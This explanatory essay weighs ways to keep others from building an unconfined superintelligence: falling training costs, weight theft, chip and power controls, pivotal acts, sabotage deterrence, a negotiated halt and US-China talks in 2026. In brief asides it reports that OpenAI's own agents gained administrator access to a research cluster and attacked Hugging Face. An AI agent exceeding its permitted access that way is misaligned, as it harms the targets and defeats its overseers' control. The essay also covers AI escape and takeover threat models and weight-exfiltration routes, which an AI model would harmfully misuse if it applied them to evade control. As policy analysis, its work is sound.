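Suppose a developer today needs 200,000 chips for three months to train a model with a dangerous ability. If the computation needed fell a thousandfold, 200 chips could do it in the same time. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the first run would draw 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes. The second would draw 300 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Falling chip prices would reduce the cost of the second run further.

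Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 with about a sixth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher. Even without counting the higher score, the computing needed fell nearly threefold a year. This agrees with the central estimate, though two models are not much evidence and GPT-4 may not have been the most efficient model possible in its day.

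Small builders may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. The trend also depends on continued research, which uses many chips. If a halt in frontier work slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the computing needed for a given result would take 17 years to fall a thousandfold, instead of six. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need now, so these figures only measure how fast that amount is falling.

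Cheaper training is the best reason to think that enforcement would eventually have to be worldwide. Today a few governments could stop nearly everyone who can train a frontier model. If 200 chips were enough to train one, they would have to watch very many ordinary businesses in every country.

### Stolen weights

A thief does not have to train a model, because the weights are a file that can be copied. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could send it out of the building in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about six months. That would be an effective barrier against hackers, but it would not stop an employee from copying the file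 onto a drive and carrying it out.

Nevo and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They thought protecting weights from the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

Spies have helped rivals catch up faster before. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. They still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Someone who stole a finished superintelligence would need only enough chips to run it, usually a tiny fraction of the number needed to train it.

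A developer that trains a superintelligence and keeps it confined also creates a file of weights that someone else could run unconfined. The developer therefore has to contain the system's actions and also keep the weights from getting out for as long as the file exists. Not training the system would avoid the risk of theft.

### Chips and electricity

The best evidence against premise 5 is that frontier training depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they use. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a state could hardly build one unnoticed.

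Sotala and Yampolskiy report a version of this argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought that chip factories were easy targets for regulation because they were few, expensive and centralised. They also cite Anthony Berglas, who proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones. According to a footnote, Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware.

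The sites where frontier models are trained are also hard to hide. One that draws 300 megawatts needs its own substation, long rows of cooling equipment and an agreement with the power company, and it is visible in satellite images even during construction. Inspectors could estimate how many chips a site holds from its power and cooling, without seeing its software.

Controls on chip factories don't affect the millions of AI chips already in use. A builder can also divide a training run among many smaller sites, though sending data between them slows the work. China has been spending heavily to build its own chip industry, which would give it less reason to respect limits imposed by foreign suppliers.

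Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls. Suppose inspectors watch every site above 10 megawatts, and training a dangerous model takes 300 megawatts today. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, builders could train that model below the limit after about 3.1 years, or after about 1.9 years if it falls sixfold a year. Inspectors could lower the limit each year, but they would then have more sites to watch and more harmless businesses to bother.

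Controlling chips can delay other builders, perhaps by several years, but the control gets harder to maintain over time. Like containment that eventually fails, it is worth having if somebody uses the extra time well. It works best if governments start while training is still expensive.

### What happens if the leaders stop

Researchers measured all these catch-up times while the leading developers were selling access to their models, publishing some of their research and losing staff to rivals, all of which make catching up easier. A follower can train its own model on answers from a leader's model, which is called distillation. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request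 for comment, and nobody has proved the claim. If it is true, the gap is narrow partly because the leaders sold access to their models.

Others also learn from a leader's success that a problem can be solved and roughly how much computing it takes. Investors will fund a second attempt much more readily than a first one that may fail.

If every leading developer stopped tomorrow, open-weight developers might reach today's frontier in four to eight months, judging by the measured lags. To go further, they would have to make discoveries that the leaders had not already made. We can infer almost nothing from the lags about how long that would take, because they were measured while open-weight developers had leaders to follow.

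If the leading developers stopped, those behind them might still build a superintelligence. Chinese companies have capable researchers who publish their own methods, and they could hire people the leaders no longer employed. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that if one country limits its research, others may try harder because the first to succeed would gain a larger advantage. James Hughes, whom they cite, argues that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. If so, a halt by the leaders alone would slow progress at the frontier and change who reached it.

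Researchers could test how much access to a model helps other developers catch up by measuring how long open-weight developers take to match the cyber abilities that OpenAI held back from the public version of GPT-6 Astra. If it takes much longer than the four to seven months that AISI found for models on general sale, selling access probably accounts for a good part of the speed at which they catch up. The comparison would be imperfect, because these developers can still learn from everything else that OpenAI sells.

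So present catch-up times are good evidence for premise 5 if the leaders carry on as they do now, but not if a developer keeps its most capable system secret, sells no access to it and protects its weights. Such a developer might have more than a few months' lead, but it would also give up most of the income that pays for its training runs.

### Earlier cases of restraint

States have limited dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. Success seems to depend on how visible the work is, how much it costs, how useful the result is in war, and whether a single violator is enough to cause disaster. The table's entries for superintelligence are guesses.

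| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High | Low | Low | High now, but falling |
| Cost | Very high | Moderate | Low | Very high now, but falling |
| Military value | Very high | Doubtful | None | Possibly decisive |
| Is one violator enough for disaster? | Probably not | Possibly | No | Possibly |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today only nine have them, although many more could afford them. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide, and instruments around the world can detect a test explosion. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have limited the number of countries that have them, but India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons despite strong opposition. The world has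 survived because a state with a few bombs can do terrible damage but can't take over the world, and because its enemies can retaliate.

Biological weapons are much easier to hide, since a laboratory that makes them looks like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. A ban without inspections failed to stop a superpower for about twenty years. There was no wider disaster because the Soviet Union never used the weapons on a large scale, but an unaligned superintelligence might cause one without its owner deciding to use it.

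Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys some twenty years later. Cloning a human would not need a large site or much money, so neither the difficulty of hiding the work nor its cost explains the restraint. The restraint probably exists because few people want a clone, most find the idea repellent, and no army has any use for one. Such restraint can fail, as it did with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but punishment after the fact would give no protection against an experiment that could kill everyone the first time it was tried.

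Superintelligence combines difficult features of all these cases. It could be as tempting to armies as nuclear weapons, and one violator might be enough for disaster. Enforcement is easier for now, mainly because the work is expensive and visible. No earlier case of restraint had to meet so strict a standard for so long.

One difference from nuclear weapons might make restraint easier. An unaligned superintelligence might kill its owners along with everyone else, whereas a nuclear bomb does not usually destroy the state that owns it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they were hard to control and might harm the side that used them. If governments came to believe the same about superintelligence, they would see much less military value in it and would give up much less by not building it. But the belief would have to be strong and widely shared. In the race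 model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team wants to avoid disaster, and some cut corners anyway.

### What restraint would cost

The direct cost of enforcement looks small compared with what builders would give up. Inspectors, satellites and records of chip sales might cost billions of dollars a year. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes companies as pursuing a significant fraction of the world's yearly output of about $100 trillion. Patients would also wait longer for treatments that a superintelligence might have found.

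States would share the burdens and benefits of restraint unequally. If every country but one stopped, that country would collect most of the profit, while nearly the whole world would bear the danger. Each government therefore has a reason to hope that the others stop first. Nuclear disarmament poses the same problem, which has been solved in principle but not in practice. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention disarmament, along with climate change, as a task on which global cooperation has been very difficult.

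Stopping a powerful state could also mean threatening it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Miller's warning that a nation losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to prevent a rival from finishing, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. The risk of nuclear war is a reason to prefer agreement to force, and to reach agreement before anyone thinks a rival is about to win.

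### Giving up AI or leaving part of it unbuilt

In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that abandoning artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not viable. They found no precedent for people permanently giving up a general, multi-purpose technology, and no theoretical reason to expect it to work in future. The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered precedents including China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries' later abandonment of the pesticide DDT and of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs have reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably does not.

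These replies are fair, but the argument about containment doesn't require stopping other builders for good. Japan went about two centuries without firearms on a large scale. If states could delay superintelligence for a quarter of that time, researchers would have about fifty years to work on alignment. A halt that ends when somebody can verify a system's goals would also serve the purpose better than a permanent one.

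One of their reasons has weakened since 2015. They cited several authors who thought AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons because it would need far less infrastructure. They also observed that cutting-edge research tends to require investments that others might detect. That observation has held up better so far, since frontier developers now build some of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world. Cheaper training may yet make AGI easier to develop unnoticed.

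Aguirre, a physicist, argues that superintelligence is "far from inevitable". He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent that combination while companies go on developing what he calls Tool AI. He would allow a machine that surpassed every chemist at designing drugs but could do little else and took no action of its own. He cites as precedents the limits governments have placed on nuclear technology, weapons in space and the bioengineering of humans. He thinks the specialised chips used for AI give governments a practical means of enforcement, because only a handful of companies make them.

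If tools could supply most of the cures and most of the profits, states would give up much less by leaving superintelligence unbuilt. Relying on tools also avoids the objection that nobody has ever relinquished a general technology, because people would keep most of AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who opposed giving up whole technologies but supported banning their dangerous parts.

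It is hard to draw a line between what to allow and what to prohibit. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who point out that attempts to clearly separate narrow AI from AGI have failed. Hughes notes that states gave up biological weapons without giving up vaccines, but he sees no comparable line between safe and dangerous AGI research. A company could also turn a tool into an agent by small steps, as the hospital might in its race with a rival. Aguirre would instead limit the amount of computing, which inspectors can measure. That is a sensible substitute while dangerous systems need far more computing than most useful tools, but it becomes less reliable as dangerous systems come to need less.

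The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulating AGI research, noted that states have successfully regulated many technologies, and considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Aguirre accepts that the main thing missing is political and social will. Neither position supports the claim that no measure could stop anybody, and both leave open whether states will be willing to take the measures needed.

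Aguirre expects that if the political will comes in time, it will come when people widely grasp what developers are doing. Goertzel and Pitt likewise thought that regulation might require an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect obvious to everyone. They warned that full human-level AI might follow soon afterwards, while negotiations over a new kind of arms control would take much longer. If the talks took five years and the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, builders would need less than half a per cent of the original amount by the time governments signed.

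## Ways to keep others from building an unconfined superintelligence

A developer with a confined superintelligence might try to use it to stop rivals rather than wait for governments to negotiate. But to stop a project in another country, the system would have to act outside its confinement, or its operators would have to act on its advice on a very large scale. Either way, confinement would no longer limit the system's effect on the world. If the developer keeps the system confined and doesn't use it against rivals, they carry on building.

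This dilemma is worst when the developer wants to use force. For example, a system told to disable every rival data centre within a day, before the owners can respond, would have to break into many well-defended networks at once, and nobody could review each step in time. The operators would have to trust its goals completely, and if they had good reason to do that, they would have little need to confine it.

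The dilemma is less severe when the developer wants to help governments police an agreement. Operators could ask the system for software that records how a data centre uses its chips, along with a formal proof that the centre's owner cannot alter the records without detection. They could check the proof without trusting the system. But the software would be useful only to governments that already wanted to limit AI.

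### Four ways to end the period of risk

Suppose five projects a year each have a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. After twenty years, the chance that none has caused one is about 37 per cent. If each project were a tenth as risky, the figure would be about 90 per cent, but it would keep falling as long as people started new projects. Dewey (2015) starts from this exponential decline in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* and asks what could end it. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in an AI's abilities to far above the human level.

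Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, describes how a disaster could happen without anyone wanting one. Somebody mistakenly misuses a system with very powerful planning. The system gathers resources and protects itself, and the side effects spread worldwide. He argues that such an accident becomes likely over many uses.

Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

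- international coordination, in which states jointly control the dangerous work;
- a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement and prevents dangerous projects itself;
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use AI to gain the power to prevent them;
- some other decisive technological advantage that gives one group the same power.

He added that a strategy has to work even if governments take over, regulate or restrict AI projects, and even if many projects are unable or unwilling to pay for robust control of their systems. Publishing a safe design would therefore not be enough, even if it worked perfectly for everyone who used it.

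A sovereign AI is unconfined by design, so its makers would need to have solved alignment well enough to let it police the whole world. Confining the AI might have been useful while they worked on alignment, but the final system would run without confinement. Other people might also object to living under a machine they had not chosen and could not remove.

An advantage from some other technology would avoid the control problem if people had invented that technology themselves. Advanced nanotechnology might be enough if it could find and disable computers anywhere. But nobody has it, and the quickest way to get it may be to ask the superintelligence. The developer would then be building a weapon without fully understanding it, much as Alice the chemist didn't fully understand what she was building.

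The AI-empowered project has attracted more interest, partly because a government could run it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. It lists seven things the project would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep its systems from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of going well, all seven would do so about 21 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, since a long lead would make several of them easier, but the project could fail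 in many ways.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls the decisive step in such a plan a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and that knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading, so soon after one group can build a system capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to as well. He concluded that the first group has to do something that stops all the others. His example was burning every GPU in the world. He said he did not advocate this, and used it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a real pivotal act would need to be.

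He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists. In his view, a system too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and if an act were both easy and sufficient, people could do it now without better AI. In the same essay he rejected the idea that a system could produce a plan that people could check and then use to save the world. If he is right, a developer cannot stop others by keeping its own system confined and carefully reading its suggestions.

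This is a strong claim to base on nobody having named a counterexample. Failing to find one does not show that none exists, and the same is true of winning arguments in the AI-box game. Still, a developer whose plan depends on a weak pivotal act must be able to say what that act is.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against a company planning to shut down every other AI project by force. He argued that the other projects would have good reason to fear the company, which would make them less willing to cooperate with it and more willing to cut corners to get ahead. He also expected the plan to damage trust within the company, even before it was carried out. He wanted many institutions to bring about the same outcome by legitimate means, instead of one group imposing it on everyone else.

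The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports his argument. In that model, greater enmity between teams can make a disaster more likely, and a planned attack on rivals would raise that enmity. A team that planned a pivotal act to prevent a catastrophe could therefore make one more likely before it had a system capable of the act.

Keeping a plan for a pivotal act secret would help only if rivals judged a developer by its declared intentions. A state that sees a foreign company approaching superintelligence will probably consider what the company or its government could do with the system, and may feel threatened even if nobody has planned anything. Critch's objection is a good reason not to plan a pivotal act, but giving up the plan would not remove all of the fear.

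### Limiting careless developers

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky argues that a cautious developer may cause a catastrophe itself if it moves too fast, but may let a careless developer take the lead if it moves too slowly. Besides being careful itself, it must therefore help to limit incautious developers, which it can do by sharing safety methods, avoiding needless races and supporting international monitoring. It can also use its AI for defence, for instance by repairing security holes before a hostile system exploits them.

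A contained system is better suited to many limited measures than to one decisive act, because engineers can confirm and repair each flaw the system reports. The developer can also give much of the defensive work to weaker systems that it understands better. None of this requires the developer to release its most capable system.

But defenders would have to repair the flaws faster than attackers could use them, and some attacks can't be stopped this way. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration, a proposal to invest heavily in defensive technologies, because they think biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. If they are right, better defences would reduce the harm a careless developer could do, but somebody would still have to stop the worst projects.

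### Deterrence by sabotage

States might hold one another back without any of them winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer.

They argue that China and the United States each have a reason to sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not they expect it to succeed. If an American project lost control of its system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If the Americans kept control, the United States might become powerful enough to dominate China. A Chinese project would pose the same dangers to the United States. Either side could begin with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run,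 and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since each knows this, neither dares to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the situation among the leading AI powers. The events of July 2026 partly support the claim about sabotage. If OpenAI's own agents could gain administrator access to one of its research clusters, a hostile intelligence service presumably could too.

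Containment would not protect a project from this threat. China could not inspect the American box, and even if it could, the Americans might open the box later or use the system's advice against China. A box that worked better would give China more reason to fear American success. Sabotage might also make an escape more likely, because an attacker who broke into a data centre to damage a confined superintelligence could open a channel for it to get out.

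The threat can deter a state only if its rivals can see what it is building early enough to respond, and if they have made clear what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states agree on clear ladders of escalation and let one another see into their data centres. They also recommend building those data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

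MAIM is meant to restrain powerful states. To keep AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose what they call nonproliferation. Governments would track where high-end chips go, partly through chip features that reveal location, and would help companies protect their models' weights. Companies would also build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on what its spies believe about a computer program. It also has to expect retaliation, perhaps from a nuclear power.

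Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made the lack of visibility his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States could miss a real breakthrough, especially one that needed few chips, or see one where there was none. False alarms could be common. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project in one year out of twenty, and spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and in 10 per cent of the others. About two thirds of the alarms would then be false, and a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit projects that posed no such danger.

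A further difficulty, according to Barnett and Scher, is that projects need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the weights, but rival states must still be able to see into the projects and sabotage them. It may be hard to find a level of security that meets both needs, because terrorists can buy or steal the tools that intelligence services use. Barnett and Scher grant that visibility and the scope for sabotage are probably high now, while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but either could fall.

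Despite these objections, the threat of sabotage might deter some developers. A company may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a data centre that has a one in five chance of being destroyed, even if its rivals are often mistaken about what happens inside. The threat could slow a race for some years, but each false alarm could start a war.

### A negotiated halt

Barnett and Scher compare four broad ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Two are the US National Project and the threat of sabotage. In the third, Light-Touch, governments leave companies mostly alone, much as they do today. Barnett and Scher favour the fourth, an international halt. The table gives their ratings of the risks. "Lock-in" means that a bad political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

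| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who already think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if people built it soon. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate the other three responses less dangerous. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

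They distinguish the halt from the "off switch", which is the laws, institutions and equipment that would let states stop AI development together if they chose to. Governments could build the off switch before they agreed on how dangerous AI was. They might need the same equipment to keep powerful AI from terrorists, so even a government that doubted the case for a halt could have reason to help build the off switch. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

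In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and supervise those of more than 10<sup>22</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that limit. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

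The draft would also require owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep those clusters where inspectors could monitor them. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. A builder who avoided monitoring by using only 16 H100s would therefore need about five years to reach the training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though he could pass 10<sup>22</sup> in under three weeks.

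Inspectors would have to account for nearly all the chips in the world. If there were ten million chips and a dangerous run needed 200,000 of them for three months, a state could do the same run in two years with 25,000, or 0.25% of the total. For the halt to last decades, inspectors must be able to detect a theft of that size. Thefts of newly made chips would be easier to detect than thefts of chips that companies have already sold and moved.

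They would also have to find out what the chips were being used for. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on MIRI's research, acknowledges that it may be hard to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The proposed international body would therefore also restrict research, partly because better algorithms would let builders do more with the same chips. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because researchers can come up with dangerous ideas at home, away from the buildings where inspectors can count chips.

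The penalties considered in the talk range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure. Enforcing the treaty by destroying infrastructure would resemble deterrence by sabotage, except that states would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, and inspectors would have looked for evidence before anyone attacked. Both differences should reduce the number of mistaken attacks. But the coalition might still have to decide whether to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

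If a state outside the agreement bought all its advanced chips abroad, the coalition could stop selling them to it, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. If the state could make its own, sanctions might not be enough, which is why the draft needs both the United States and China from the start. A smaller state might stay out to attract companies, so the coalition would have to offer members benefits, such as access to the AI that the treaty allowed.

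Some critics think a halt could make the eventual danger worse. If researchers kept improving algorithms and factories kept making chips, a builder who resumed work after ten years could make a very large jump, with no intermediate systems to learn from. A badly enforced halt would also hold back the developers who obeyed it, who would probably be the more careful ones. The draft's limits on research and chips address the first criticism in principle, but they make the agreement harder to negotiate. Only effective enforcement could address the second.

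A slowdown would require less of states. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of AI development. Under what he calls Plan A, the United States and China would make a verified deal to slow down, show each other and the public much more of what their developers were doing, and spread the benefits of AI widely. Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of. He expects the world's economy might double every year even under the slowdown. If so, governments could sign without giving up most of the profit, but they would be supervising far more powerful systems than the MIRI draft would allow anyone to train.

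### What governments had done by late 2026

As of September 2026, no government had banned superintelligence, although more politicians wanted to. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to ban its development until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States.

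Wang, who had proposed deterrence by sabotage the year before, published an essay in November 2026 on the risk of losing control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wants researchers to leave what he calls the default path. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

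Christiano, who was head of safety at the American government body CAISI from 2024 to 2026, also wants developers to slow down. In the lectures he and Wiblin published in November, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. His third lecture covers how to get there through transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. He also warns that simply shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

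Christiano's argument for slowing down now is similar to Barnett and Scher's argument for an off switch. In both cases, states would need to prepare before the moment of greatest danger because they could not invent inspections and train inspectors during an emergency. Slowing down now would also give developers more time before that moment.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for any such plan, have started to talk about AI. President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes each side's account. The two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue. Trump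 uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the White House's name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first exchange in September, and the governments had set the next one for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網).

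The incident channel could make accidental war less likely. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station, China might think the American government had attacked it, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the government can't explain an attack before it knows what happened. In July OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been Chinese, the American government would have had no explanation to give China during that week.

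Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

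Such an agreement would be worth having, but it concerns how armies use AI and would not limit what anybody builds. A superintelligence in a company's data centre could escape even if no military had given it a weapon. Human approval can also become a formality, as it may with some missile defences.

Trump's own position is unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If a government believes that second statement, it has a strong reason to break an agreement to stop.

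Washington was meanwhile trying to keep its lead. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the restrictions could delay a Chinese superintelligence. They would not slow an American one. Trump also accepts that China will develop its own chips if it cannot buy them. With its own chips, China might be less willing to sign a treaty, and the coalition would lose a way to enforce one.

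### Near rivals, small builders and thieves

A plan to stop other builders has to deal with three very different groups. A near rival is a large developer a few months behind the leader. A late small builder might train a dangerous system years from now, when 200 chips are enough. A thief needs only a copy of someone else's weights and the chips to run them.

| Approach | Near rival | Late small builder | Thief |
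|---|---|---|---|
| One project takes control | Works only if it acts before the rival catches up | Needs permanent surveillance | A copy may give the thief equal power |
| Sabotage | Large sites are easy to find and threaten | Small sites are hard to find | Security weak enough for sabotage also helps thieves |
| Negotiated halt | Works if the rival's government joins and complies | Works until training gets too cheap | Leaves no superintelligence to steal |

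The closest rival is the most urgent problem and the easiest to find. If it is four to eight months behind, a project that wants to take control has only that long to verify that its system is aligned and then use it, and verification alone may take years. Sabotage could delay the rival further. A halt would last longer than the delay from sabotage and carry less risk of war, but so far neither the United States nor China has offered to stop.

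A halt protects best against theft because it prevents anyone from creating a superintelligence that could be stolen. The other two approaches either let projects get close to superintelligence or require one project to build it. Under a halt, a thief could still steal today's models, which might help him develop a better one. Inspectors would then have to find his chips, as they would any other illegal builder's.

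No approach easily stops a small group that builds a superintelligence later, when doing so takes less computing. Suppose that a dangerous model today would take 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly what 200,000 chips could do in three months. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops below the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in about six years. If limits on research slow the decline to a factor of 1.5 each year, that takes about 16 years. The coalition would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. An aligned superintelligence could do this, if people were willing to give a machine that much power.

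Even solving alignment would not make small builders harmless, since they might not use the solution. Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, argued that learning to control AI is only "delaying the inevitable" with respect to the need for global coordination, though he still thought the work was very valuable. Aligned systems would probably make it easier for states to negotiate and to check one another's promises, but the states would still have to agree on what to forbid.
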